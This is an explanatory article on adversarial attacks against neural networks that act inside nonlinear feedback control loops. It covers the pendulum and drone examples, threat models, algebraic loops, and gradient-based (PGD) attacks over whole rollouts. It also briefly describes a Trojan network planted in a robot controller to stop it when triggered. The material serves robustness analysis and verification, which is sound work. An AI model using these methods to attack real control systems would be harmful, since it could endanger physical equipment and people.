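# Adversarial examples against neural networks in nonlinear control loops

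## Neural networks in feedback loops and attacks on them

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but makes a neural network's output badly wrong. Researchers first studied such inputs in image classifiers. Neural networks also steer robots and balance machines, where they work inside a feedback loop. The network's output moves a physical system, sensors measure the result, and that measurement becomes the network's next input. An error in one input may die away over the following steps, persist, or grow, depending as much on the physical system as on the network. Researchers therefore use machine learning to find harmful inputs and control theory to work out how those inputs affect a moving system.

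### The loop and its stability

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state $x$ is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, settles its future; for a pendulum these are the angle and the angular velocity. Sensors deliver a measurement $y$, which may be the whole state, a part of it or a camera image. The controller turns the measurement into a control input $u$, such as a motor torque. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, write one time step of the plant as

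$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad y_t = h(x_t).$$

The loop is closed when $u$ depends on $y$. A Caltech textbook site defines feedback as an interaction between dynamical systems in which each influences the other. Because of this mutual influence, judging a controller requires looking at the system it controls as well.

The standard small example is a pendulum that a motor at the pivot has to hold upright. With the angle $\theta$ measured from the upright position, the version in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) obeys

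$$ml^2\ddot\theta = mgl\sin\theta + u + d,$$

where the mass $m$ is 1 kg, the length $l$ is 1 m, $g$ is the acceleration of gravity and $d$ is a disturbance, made up of friction and a small outside torque that oscillates once a second. Gravity pushes the pendulum away from upright, and harder the further it leans.

A loop is linear if its responses are proportional to their causes, so that doubling a disturbance doubles the deviation. This loop is nonlinear because of the sine, the limit on the motor's torque and, if the controller is a neural network, the network itself. Suppose the controller follows the law $u = -20\theta - 5\dot\theta$ and the torque is capped at $mgl/3$, or 3.27 N m, the proportion that Yang and colleagues use for their own pendulum. Near upright, the motor pushes back with 20 N m per radian of lean while gravity pulls with only 9.81, so the pendulum returns. But at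 a lean of 19.5 degrees, gravity's torque reaches 3.27 N m, the most the motor can supply. Without friction or outside torques, a pendulum released at rest at 19 degrees comes back, and one released at 20 degrees falls.

The upright position is stable here because a pendulum that starts close enough to it stays close and returns. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the undisturbed loop returns to upright. It includes rest at 19 degrees but not at 20. An invariant set is a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside.

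Solving the equations of motion for every starting state is usually hopeless, and engineers prove stability indirectly. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, his course notes at MIT, begins with a pendulum that hangs down and has friction. Its energy falls whenever it moves, so it must end up at rest, and one knows this without having solved anything. A Lyapunov function $V$ generalises the energy: it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and it falls along every trajectory. In discrete time Yang and colleagues require

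$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t),$$

so that with $\kappa = 0.1$ the function loses at least a tenth of its value at each step. Suppose this holds for every state with $V(x) < \rho$ in some box, and no step from such a state leads out of the box. Then no trajectory can get out of that set, because $V$ would have to rise on the way. The set is invariant, and it lies inside the region of attraction.

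A weaker form of the conclusion still holds under disturbances. Tedrake's example is the one-dimensional system $\dot x = -x + x^3 + \alpha$, with an unknown push $\alpha$ smaller than ¼ in either direction. Without the push, every state that starts between −1 and 1 converges to zero. With it, the state may never settle at zero, because at $x = 0.25$ the restoring pull is only 0.234, and a push close to ¼ overcomes it. But at $|x| \approx 0.82$, the function $V = \tfrac12 x^2$ changes at a rate of at most $-0.222 + 0.204$, which is negative, so no permitted push can carry the state from inside this bound to outside it. Guarantees against attacks often take this form, ensuring that the state stays within a region but not that it reaches the target.

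### Three places for a network

In the most direct arrangement, the network $\pi$ is the controller, so $u_t = \pi(y_t)$. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) studies loops of this kind. Often the network learns by copying a conventional controller. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) tested two controllers trained this way. The robot controller in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) was also trained this way, and its accumulated tracking error was 57.84, against 54.82 for the original. It therefore copied the original closely under normal conditions, but tracking error under those conditions does not measure how a controller responds to inputs that normal driving never produces.

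Yang and colleagues build one safeguard into the formula for their controller:

$$u = \mathrm{clamp}\big(\phi(x) - \phi(x^*) + u^*\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is the network, $x^*$ is the target state, $u^*$ is the input that holds the plant there, and "clamp" limits the result to the actuator's range. Regardless of its training, the network gives the correct input at the target. A measurement falsified by $\delta$ defeats this guarantee, because the network computes the input for $x^* + \delta$ while the plant is at $x^*$.

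In a second arrangement, a conventional controller remains the main controller, and the network supplies either a model of dynamics that engineers could not write down or a correction. The network in *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) runs in parallel with the loop and helps estimate an attack signal, and the system uses the estimate to recover. An error in such a network reaches the plant only through the conventional controller. An attack therefore depends on the effective control law, the single function from measured state to control input that the controller and network form together.

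Third, the network can estimate the state from sensors that do not show it fully. Control engineers call such an estimator an observer. The one that Yang and colleagues train has the form

$$\hat x_{t+1} = f(\hat x_t,u_t) + \phi_{\mathrm{obs}}\big(\hat x_t,\, y_t - h(\hat x_t)\big) - \phi_{\mathrm{obs}}(\hat x_t, 0).$$

The observer predicts the next state from the plant's equations, and the network computes a correction from the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. The correction is zero when the two match. Because the estimate $\hat x$ carries over from step to step, one false measurement can keep distorting the control input after the sensor has recovered. Analysing the loop requires tracking the estimation error together with the true state, as *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) does, so a pendulum with two state variables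 becomes a problem with four.

### Attacks on a single decision

For a classifier the matter is simpler, since there is one input and one answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs with small, deliberately worst-case perturbations that lead the model to a wrong answer given with high confidence. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ for the largest change allowed to any one input number. Let $L(x,c)$ be the loss, which grows as the network's answer for the input $x$ departs from the correct label $c$. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

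$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,c)\big).$$

The gradient shows whether increasing each input number would raise or lower the loss. The attack then changes every number by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss.

The reason such a crude method works is easiest to see in a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the attack shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. For 10,000 inputs, weights of average size 0.1 and an allowance of 0.01, the shift is 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by about 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. With an allowance of a quarter of the brightness range, the attack raised the error rate of a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from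 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network that classified the full set of digits got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong.

The single step is quick to compute and can miss. Suppose the loss along one input is $\delta - 10\delta^2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The gradient at zero points upwards, the attack jumps to 0.1, and the loss there is zero again, as though nobody had attacked. The maximum lies halfway, at 0.05. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) makes the general point that the method's design aims at speed and not at the best perturbation, and that many small steps do better. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the iterated version:

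$$\delta^{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{k} + a\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\delta^{k},c)\big)\Big).$$

After each step of size $a$, the attack recomputes the gradient and clips the total perturbation to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. In the example, the perturbation reaches its maximum after two steps of 0.025 and stops there.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs found many different perturbations with very similar losses, and they conjectured that no method using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that their search might have missed isolated perturbations with much higher losses, which is why a failed attack is evidence of robustness but does not prove it.

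### What changes in a loop

All of this treats the network as something that answers once. Wang and colleagues call that the static setting and contrast it with the dynamic one, in which the output affects later inputs. If an attacker changes the measurement at each step by $\delta_t$, the loop follows

$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\ \pi(h(x_t)+\delta_t)\big).$$

In a feedback loop, each perturbation changes the states that later perturbations act on, so the attacker has to choose the whole sequence together. A pendulum controller reads only two numbers at each step, far too few for many tiny changes to add up as they do in attacks on image classifiers, but over 200 steps the attacker can set 400 numbers. The steps together form one function that the attacker can differentiate. Researchers have attacked learned policies since 2017.

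Harm also needs a new definition, because a controller has no correct label and a wrong output may not matter. Suppose a network has exactly learned the control law for the earlier pendulum with the 3.27 N m motor. If a single angle reading, used for a hundredth of a second, is wrong by 1 radian, the network commands full torque in the wrong direction. This is about the worst output it can produce, but the pendulum gains a speed of only 0.03 radians per second, which the loop then removes. If every reading is instead wrong by 0.05 radians (3 degrees), the pendulum stays up but settles at a lean of 0.098 radians, nearly twice the error. Above a constant error of 0.176 radians (about 10 degrees), the motor is too weak to hold the pendulum at any balance point, so it falls. That threshold is less than a fifth of the one-time error from which the pendulum recovered. A constant error is only one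 of the permitted sequences, and a better-timed sequence may make the pendulum fall with smaller errors.

So one judges an attack by the plant's trajectory. Wang and colleagues ask whether the state, measurement and control input always stay within fixed limits. Yaghoubi and Fainekos score how well the trajectory meets a stated requirement. They call this score robustness. It is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't, and its size is the margin. Falsification is the search for a starting state or input signal that makes the score negative. Their requirements concern the plant, and the score does not depend directly on the network's internal memory, even when it has one.

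### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. False measurements mislead the controller without directly changing the plant. An outside disturbance, such as a gust or a shove, moves the plant, and the sensors measure that movement correctly. Wang and colleagues let one perturbation signal enter both the state and the measurement, with separate matrices to set how strongly it acts on each. Yaghoubi and Fainekos let the adversary choose the initial state from a given set and an input signal for the whole test. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) includes the perturbation in the plant's next-state function, which therefore returns a set of possible next states instead of a single one. Verification then has to distinguish states that must reach a given region under every perturbation from states that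 may reach it under some perturbation. Proving that a robot arrives at its goal requires showing that it does so under every perturbation, while proving that it avoids a wall requires showing that no perturbation can make it hit the wall.

The Trojan attack on the robot controller differs from an adversarial example because the attacker must first plant a second network in the controller. When triggered, this network multiplies the wheel commands by a factor, which is near zero if the attacker wants to stop the robot. An adversarial example requires no such tampering because it exploits weaknesses that remain after normal training.

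Most of the work described here limits the size of the perturbation at each step, $|\delta_t| \le \varepsilon$. The alternative is to limit the sum of squares over the whole run. A perturbation of 0.01 at every step has a sum of squares of 1 after 10,000 steps, and the sum grows without bound. Proofs that assume a finite sum therefore do not cover an attacker who never stops. Wang and colleagues used a per-step limit on an infinite run to cover such an attacker.

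An attacker on a control loop may know about the network, the plant, or both. PGD needs gradients, so an attacker who runs it on the true loop must know the network's weights and the plant's equations, which is the white-box case. The gray-box method of Yaghoubi and Fainekos uses only linear approximations of the closed loop at points along a trajectory, which common engineering software supplies without revealing the network's architecture. A black-box attacker can only run the system and observe it. *NeuralExplorer* (2020) describes a black-box search that tries several shifts of the starting state, keeps the one expected to bring the trajectory nearest to an unsafe state, and repeats. The equations for many plants are in textbooks, and keeping the network secret gives limited protection because, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, one adversarial example often fools several networks with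 different architectures or training data.

In these formulas, the largest deviation that any error sequence within the bound can cause is the same whether an attacker chooses the sequence or a cheap sensor produces it, so a proof that covers one case covers the other. Independent random errors rarely combine the way an attacker would combine them, and Wang and colleagues found that their attack exposed weaknesses that exhaustive random simulation had missed. A successful attack therefore shows that a failure is possible, but not how often noise would cause it. However, sensor errors are not always independent from one reading to the next. An angle sensor mounted 11 degrees off gives the same error at every step, which makes the pendulum described above fall over without any attacker.

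## Theory: deriving one function from the controller, the network and the plant

A constant sensor offset is easy to test because each offset needs only one simulation. Errors that change from step to step can form too many sequences to simulate individually. Even with only ten candidate values per reading, 200 readings of one sensor allow $10^{200}$ sequences. Gradient methods such as PGD avoid this enumeration, but they need one differentiable function that maps the perturbations to the outcome. An analyst builds this function in two stages, first combining everything that happens within a time step and then chaining the steps.

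### One step of the loop

Suppose that the sensors measure the whole state and that a network $N$ is the controller. Substituting its output for the falsified measurement, $u_t = N(x_t+\delta_t)$, into the plant's equation gives the closed-loop map

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t,\delta_t) = f\big(x_t,\ N(x_t+\delta_t)\big).$$

The true state appears twice here, because the plant moves from where it really is while the network responds to the falsified position. Let subscripts stand for derivatives, which are matrices when there are several variables. The chain rule then gives

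$$F_x = f_x + f_u N_x, \qquad F_\delta = f_u N_x.$$

$F_x$ describes how an existing deviation carries over into the next step, and $F_\delta$ describes how much deviation a new perturbation adds. Both depend on the network's slope $N_x$, so a designer who flattens the network to reduce the effect of false readings also weakens its response to true ones. If $N_x = 0$, false readings have no effect, but an unstable plant such as the upright pendulum falls even without an attack.

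Yaghoubi and Fainekos made this substitution in continuous time in 2018. They merged the network with the plant and wrote the result as $\dot x = f(x,w)$, where $w$ is the input signal the tester may choose. If the network is recurrent, meaning that it keeps an internal memory from one moment to the next, that memory becomes part of the state $x$.

Enlarging the state also handles several other designs. Some controllers read the last few measurements instead of just the latest one. For these, Wang and colleagues add the past measurements to the state vector, so that the controller again depends only on the present (larger) state. A trained observer's estimate can be added to the state in the same way. The drawback is a larger state, since a controller that reads the last ten values of two sensors adds 18 numbers. If an attacker falsifies a single reading to this controller, it stays in the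 enlarged state for nine more steps and affects the control input at each of them.

### A conventional controller around the network

When a conventional controller uses the network's output, the analyst first needs the effective control law. This takes nothing more than substitution as long as the network's inputs are measurements. The design that Goswami, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023), in *Data-Driven Deep Learning Based Feedback Linearization of Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, tested in simulation is of this type. Feedback linearisation is a technique in which the controller cancels the plant's nonlinear behaviour, so that an ordinary linear controller can steer what is left. The control law is

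$$u = \alpha(x) + \beta(x)\,v,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are neural networks and $v$ is the linear controller's command. A third network $\phi$ converts the state into coordinates in which the plant moves linearly, and a linear controller with gain $K$ would compute $v = -K\phi(x)$. If all the networks read the falsified state, the effective control law is

$$u = \alpha(x+\delta) - \beta(x+\delta)\,K\,\phi(x+\delta).$$

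For a single measured variable, its slope with respect to $\delta$ is $\alpha_x + \beta_x v + \beta v_x$. The middle term grows with $v$, so the same sensor error has a larger effect when the linear controller outputs a large correction.

Goswami and colleagues also point out that the three networks are not unique, because doubling $\beta$ everywhere and halving $v$ leaves $u$ unchanged. They give this as their reason for judging the networks by the trajectories they produce instead of comparing them with a textbook solution. The doubled network has twice the slope, but the loop is no more vulnerable to attack. A limit on the slope of $\beta$ alone therefore gives no information about how the loop responds to a false reading.

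### When the network's input includes the control

Substitution fails if the network also takes the control input as one of its inputs. A designer may have good reason for this. The force of the air on a drone, for example, depends on how fast the rotors are turning, so a network that predicts the force needs the motor commands. Let $k$ be the conventional controller, which combines the state with the network's output. Then

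$$u = k\big(x,\ N(x+\delta,\,u)\big),$$

with $u$ on both sides. The controller needs the prediction to choose the control, and the network needs the control to make the prediction. Control engineers call this an algebraic loop, since the circle closes within a single instant and not over time. Wang and colleagues rule such loops out by assumption, so their analysis does not have to deal with the problem.

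One way to solve the equation is to guess $u$, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. This works if the right-hand side is a contraction, which means that it brings any two guesses closer together. There must be a number $q<1$ such that

$$\big\|k(x,N(x+\delta,u)) - k(x,N(x+\delta,u'))\big\| \le q\,\|u-u'\|$$

for every pair of admissible control inputs, and the right-hand side must itself always be admissible. There is then exactly one solution, and each repetition shrinks the remaining error to at most $q$ times its previous size. For smooth functions on a convex set of control inputs it is enough that $\|k_N N_u\| \le q$ everywhere. Without the condition there may still be one solution, but there may be several. The equation $u = 2\tanh u$ has three, at 0 and at about ±1.915, and the control input would then depend on the first guess. In that case there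 is no single effective control law to attack or to bound.

Where the solution is unique, its sensitivity follows from a short calculation. Change the perturbation by a small amount $d\delta$ and let $du$ be the resulting change in the control. The network's output changes for two reasons, its measured input and its control input, so that

$$du = k_N\big(N_x\,d\delta + N_u\,du\big).$$

Moving the terms in $du$ to the left and inverting gives

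$$\frac{du}{d\delta} = \big(I - k_N N_u\big)^{-1} k_N N_x.$$

Ignoring the circle would give only the factor $k_N N_x$, and the inverse accounts for the circle. In the scalar case, the inverse is $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ when $k_N N_u = 0.8$, and $1/1.8$, or about 0.56, when $k_N N_u = -0.8$. In the repeated guesses with 0.8, a first change of 1 in the control causes a further change of 0.8, then 0.64, and so on, for a total of 5. With −0.8, the changes alternate in sign and largely cancel.

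Two loops can use the same network, with $N_u = 0.8$, and differ only in whether the conventional controller adds the network's output ($k_N = 1$) or subtracts it ($k_N = -1$). A given sensor error can then move the control nine times as far in one loop as in the other, and testing the network by itself cannot reveal this difference.

The lower sensitivity isn't necessarily the safer one. If the state really moves, and the sensors report it correctly, the response is

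$$\frac{du}{dx} = \big(I - k_N N_u\big)^{-1}\big(k_x + k_N N_x\big),$$

which contains the same inverse. Take the plant $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$ with the controller $u = -0.05x + N$, and let the network be $N = -0.05(x+\delta) + bu$. With $b = 0.8$, solving for the control gives $u = -0.5x - 0.25\delta$, and the loop obeys $x_{t+1} = 0.7x_t - 0.25\delta_t$, which settles quickly. With $b = -0.8$ a sensor error moves the control only a ninth as far. But the correction has shrunk by the same factor, the loop obeys $x_{t+1} = 1.144x_t - 0.028\delta_t$, and it diverges with no attacker at all.

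The same algebra appears in work on a different kind of loop. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, study controllers in which neurons may feed one another in a circle. The vector of neuron outputs $\eta$ solves

$$\eta = \varphi(W\eta + Uy + b), \qquad u = Ky + V\eta + d,$$

where $y$ is the measurement, $\varphi$ is the activation function and the remaining letters are trained weights. They derive the slope

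$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial y} = K + V(I - DW)^{-1}DU,$$

with $D$ the diagonal matrix of activation slopes. The inverse plays the same part as before, with $DW$ in place of $k_N N_u$. Their circle lies entirely within the controller, their plants are linear, and they use the derivative to train controllers, not to attack them.

They also give a sufficient condition for a unique solution, which for common activation functions is that the absolute values in each row of $W$ sum to less than 1. Under a somewhat weaker condition, they bound the controller's total response to a change in the measurement by $|K| + |V|(I-|W|)^{-1}|U|$ times that change. Because it uses absolute values, this bound does not distinguish amplification from cancellation. For a single neuron with $K=0$, $U=V=1$ and an activation slope of 1, the bound is 5 for both $W=0.8$ and $W=-0.8$. This is exact for the positive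 weight but nine times the true value for the negative one. An engineer who relies on the bound will be safe but may reject a sound controller.

### Neural Lander, a drone with such a loop

A quadrotor that descends close to the ground gets extra lift from its own airflow, and the effect is hard to model. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, trained a network to predict this force and built it into a conventional controller. The network has four hidden layers, and its inputs are the drone's height, velocity and attitude together with the motor commands. The controller works out the total force it needs, subtracts the part that the network predicts the air will supply, and has the rotors supply the rest. In their notation,

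$$B_0 u = \begin{bmatrix}\big(\bar f_d - \hat f_a(\zeta,u)\big)\cdot \hat k\\ \tau_d\end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $u$ holds the squared speeds of the four motors, and $B_0$ converts them into thrust and torques. The desired force is $\bar f_d$, the network's prediction is $\hat f_a$, the network's measured inputs are $\zeta$, the thrust direction is $\hat k$, and the desired torques are $\tau_d$. The motor speeds appear on both sides of the equation.

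Shi and colleagues prove that repeated guessing converges to a unique solution if

$$\sigma(B_0^{-1})\cdot L_a < 1.$$

The first factor is the most that $B_0^{-1}$ can stretch any vector. The second, $L_a$, is the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it. An engineer can enforce the contraction condition in this form during training by using spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weight matrix by the most it can stretch a vector and then rescales it so that $L_a$ cannot exceed a chosen value.

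Like the bound of Calafiore and El Ghaoui, the condition treats both signs of the loop alike. Here the sign is probably favourable, at least for sensitivity. In a plot by Shi and colleagues for a height of 0.2 m, the predicted vertical force rises with rotor speed. More thrust therefore leads to a larger prediction, which the controller subtracts, so it commands less thrust. This corresponds to −0.8 in the scalar case, not +0.8. However, the plot covers only one condition, so the sign may differ at other heights and attitudes, and it does not show torques.

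At each update, the drone's controller inserts the previous motor command on the right-hand side and computes a new one, without repeating the calculation until it converges. The previous command is therefore part of the state, and the closed-loop map has to take the pair $(x_t, u_{t-1})$. If the drone stays where it is and one reading is wrong for one update, the error in the command starts as the direct effect of that reading and is multiplied by $c$ at each later update, where $c$ is the scalar value of $k_N N_u$. If the reading stays wrong, the error in the command builds up to $1/(1-c)$ times the direct effect. An analyst who attacked the exactly solved equation instead would get the effect of a lasting error right but misjudge that of a brief one.

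There is also a stability theorem. It states that a combined measure of position and velocity error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

$$\frac{\epsilon_m}{\lambda - L_a\rho}.$$

In this formula $\epsilon_m$ is the network's largest prediction error, $\lambda$ is the smallest feedback gain, and $\rho$ limits how much the motor command may change in one update, relative to the tracking error. The theorem assumes correct measurements. If an attacker falsifies only the network's inputs, by at most $\varepsilon$, the prediction shifts by at most $L_a\varepsilon$, and the same proof steps work with $\epsilon_m + L_a\varepsilon$ in place of $\epsilon_m$. However, the justification for the limit $\rho$ does not cover this attack. Shi and colleagues neglect changes in the network's measured inputs between updates, which is reasonable when the readings follow the drone's actual motion,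 but an attacker can change a reading abruptly at every update.

In flight tests, a conventional controller without the network stopped the drone 13 cm above the ground, while Neural Lander brought it all the way down. On an elliptical course that passed close above a table, Neural Lander cut the height error from 15.3 cm to 2.7 cm. A version trained without spectral normalisation produced unexpected commands that could end in a crash. The loss of the contraction property could explain this, but so could poor predictions outside the training data, where the unnormalised network was much less smooth. The flights don't show which explanation is right. They show that a circular control law can fly well, but they didn't test its resistance to attack, because nobody falsified a measurement.

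### From one step to a whole run

With the closed-loop map in hand, the rest is repetition. Applying $F$ to its own result $T$ times gives the rollout function

$$x_T = G(x_0,\delta_0,\dots,\delta_{T-1}) = F\big(\cdots F(F(x_0,\delta_0),\delta_1)\cdots,\ \delta_{T-1}\big).$$

Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022) study the case without perturbations in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*. They write $x_t = g_t(x_0)$ for the state that the loop reaches at time $t$ from the starting state $x_0$, so their $g_T$ is $G$ with every $\delta_t$ set to zero. They search for the starting state that puts the final state furthest from the target.

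The attacker also needs a harm function $\ell(x_T)$, for instance the squared distance from the target, and its derivative with respect to every perturbation. The obvious way to get the derivatives is to change one number slightly, simulate again and compare. For 200 steps and two readings per step, that means 401 simulations for a single gradient. Working backwards takes one simulation and one pass of about the same length:

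$$\lambda_T = \nabla\ell(x_T), \qquad \lambda_t = F_x^{\mathsf T}\lambda_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta_t} = F_\delta^{\mathsf T}\lambda_{t+1},$$

with $F_x$ and $F_\delta$ evaluated at the state and perturbation of step $t$. The vector $\lambda_t$ gives the change in final harm per unit of change in the state at time $t$. At the end of the run this is just the slope of the harm function. One step earlier, a small change in the state first passes through $F_x$ and then has the effect already computed, which is what the middle equation expresses. A perturbation at step $t$ acts through the next state, so $F_\delta$ multiplies $\lambda_{t+1}$. If the controller contains an algebraic loop, one only has to put the implicit derivatives of $u$ into $F_x$ and $F_\delta$. Each step then requires solving a small linear system, and there is no need to differentiate through the repeated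 guesses.

Control theorists call $\lambda$ the costate, and machine learning researchers call its calculation backpropagation. Havens and colleagues use it to get $\lambda_0$, the gradient with respect to the starting state. Yaghoubi and Fainekos had earlier used the continuous-time form to get gradients with respect to both the starting state and the whole input signal. Their recursion starts from the moment when the trajectory comes closest to breaking its requirement, or breaks it worst, which may be before the end of the run. For example, a robot that hits a wall halfway through has broken the requirement even if it then returns to its target. An alternative is to sum the harm over all steps, which adds the gradient of each step's harm to $\lambda_t$ during the backward pass.

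PGD on the rollout function then repeats three operations:

1. Simulate the loop with the current perturbations and store the states.
2. Run the recursion backwards to get $\partial\ell/\partial\delta_t$ for every step.
3. Update all the perturbations at once, by $\delta_t \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta_t + a\,\mathrm{sign}(F_\delta^{\mathsf T}\lambda_{t+1})\big)$.

Changing $\delta_0$ alters every state that follows, so after each update the stored states are out of date and the simulation has to run again before the next gradient is computed.

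The two papers take the step differently. Yaghoubi and Fainekos use the gradient rather than its sign, and they lengthen the step after a success and shorten it after a failure. Havens and colleagues jump straight to the edge of the permitted set in the direction of the gradient, because they expect the worst starting point to lie there. When each component of the perturbation is limited to size $\varepsilon$, the corresponding jump is $\delta_t = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(F_\delta^{\mathsf T}\lambda_{t+1})$.

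Methods for computing worst cases in nonlinear loops predate attacks on neural networks. Tierno, Murray and Doyle (1995), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Performance Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems*, gave an algorithm that checks necessary conditions for an uncertain system to meet its performance requirements. If one of these conditions fails, the system does not meet its requirements, and a successful attack shows the same thing. Tierno (1996), in *A computational approach to nonlinear system analysis*, reported that engineers at the time mostly analysed nonlinear loops through their linearisations or by extensive simulation. A loop with one state and one neuron shows how much a linearisation can miss.

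### A loop with one neuron

Let the plant be $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$, whose state grows by a fifth at each step if nothing acts on it. Let the controller be a single neuron, $N(x) = -0.3\tanh x$. The closed-loop map is

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t - 0.3\tanh(x_t+\delta_t).$$

The function tanh is close to its argument near zero and levels off at ±1, so the control can never exceed 0.3 in magnitude. Without perturbations, the loop is in equilibrium where the growth $0.2x$ equals the correction $0.3\tanh x$, which happens at zero and at about ±1.29. A state that starts between the outer two points returns to zero, and one that starts beyond them diverges, so the region of attraction is $|x|<1.29$.

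An engineer who linearises the loop at zero replaces $\tanh(x+\delta)$ by $x+\delta$ and gets

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t - 0.3\delta_t.$$

Suppose every reading is too low by $\varepsilon$, so that $\delta_t = -\varepsilon$. Setting $x_{t+1} = x_t$ gives a resting point at $3\varepsilon$. In the linear model, the resting error is therefore three times the bias, and the loop stays stable for any bias.

In the true loop a resting point must satisfy $0.2x = 0.3\tanh(x-\varepsilon)$. With $s = x-\varepsilon$ for the value that the neuron receives, this becomes

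$$\varepsilon = 1.5\tanh s - s.$$

The right-hand side cannot be arbitrarily large. Its derivative, $1.5(1-\tanh^2 s) - 1$, is zero where $\tanh s = 1/\sqrt3$, and its maximum there is

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{\sqrt3}{2} - \mathrm{artanh}\frac{1}{\sqrt3} \approx 0.208.$$

For a larger bias, the equation has no solution on this side, so a state that starts at zero has no equilibrium to settle at.

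| Bias $\varepsilon$ | Resting point, linear model | Resting point, true loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.151 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.309 |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.486 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.744 |
| 0.21 | 0.63 | none |

The linear model is off by at most about 3% up to a bias of 0.1, and this error does not indicate what happens at larger biases. As the bias grows, the resting point moves up and the boundary of the region of attraction moves down, from 1.29 without a bias to 0.97 with a bias of 0.20. The resting point and the boundary meet at $\varepsilon^*$, at a state of about 0.87. There the neuron's slope has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, so each further unit of deviation adds exactly enough correction to offset the plant's growth, and beyond that point the growth exceeds the correction.

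A bias of 0.21 makes the state diverge in the loop, but at $x = 0$ it changes the control by only 0.062, about a fifth of the largest correction the neuron can make. A test that compared the network's outputs with and without the bias would find a modest, smooth change, so it would not reveal the divergence either.

A constant bias looks like a crude attack, but in this loop nothing within the same bound does worse. The derivatives are

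$$F_x = 1.2 - 0.3\,\mathrm{sech}^2(x+\delta) \ge 0.9, \qquad F_\delta = -0.3\,\mathrm{sech}^2(x+\delta) < 0,$$

where $\mathrm{sech}^2 = 1-\tanh^2$. A lower reading always leads to a higher next state, and a higher state always leads to a higher one after it. Compare any permitted sequence with the constant one, starting both from the same state. After one step the constant sequence is at least as high, and if it is at least as high after $t$ steps, it is also at least as high after $t+1$. By induction no other sequence ever overtakes it. By symmetry, readings that are always too high do the most harm in the other direction. It follows that no sequence of errors smaller than $\varepsilon^*$, however cleverly timed, can drive the state from zero to infinity. The same ordering yields a guaranteed safe interval for the loop.

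This property, monotonicity, also simplifies the backward recursion. With no perturbations and the state at zero, the last perturbation changes the final state by $-0.3$ per unit, the one before it by $-0.27$ and the one before that by $-0.243$. These effects all have the same sign, whatever the states and perturbations are. If the attacker maximises $x_T$, a single update with a large enough step therefore gives the worst sequence. The pendulum in the earlier example is not monotone, because with its controller a larger lean makes the next angular velocity smaller. Its worst sequence may change sign from step to step, so one has to search for it.

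### Where the method fails

Even in the one-neuron loop, small changes to the set-up can make PGD fail. If the harm is $x_T^2$ instead of $x_T$, and the state and perturbations all start at zero, then the final state is zero. The harm function's slope is therefore zero, every $\lambda_t$ is zero, and PGD never changes the perturbations. Random initial perturbations fix this, but PGD can then get stuck at a local maximum of the harm. For example, when the loop starts at $x_0 = 1$ and the bound is 0.2, readings that are always too low push the state to infinity, because 1 is above the boundary of 0.97. But if the random perturbations make the final state negative, PGD follows the gradient towards readings that are too high. It then settles at a final state of −0.74, where no small change to the sequence can increase the harm. In a long run, the last few random errors determine the sign of $x_T$,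 so roughly half of the random starts end this way, and an analyst who tried only one might conclude that the loop is safe.

A run can be too long or too short. When the state is near zero, each backward step multiplies $\lambda$ by 0.9, so after 100 steps it has fallen to 0.00003 of its initial value. Far from zero, the neuron saturates and the factor approaches 1.2, which would multiply $\lambda$ by about 83 million over 100 steps. Using only the sign of the gradient helps somewhat, but it doesn't prevent rounding errors or overflow. Havens and colleagues advise against a very long horizon because the gradient becomes too small to guide the search, since almost every final state within the region of attraction is close to the target. They also warn that a short horizon no longer approximates stability. In the one-neuron loop with a bias of 0.21, the state moves slowly past the former resting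 point. After 100 steps it has reached about 0.81, which is less than some of the resting points under harmless biases, and it takes nearly 400 steps to pass 1.29. An analyst who computed an attack over 100 steps would have the right perturbations but see no failure.

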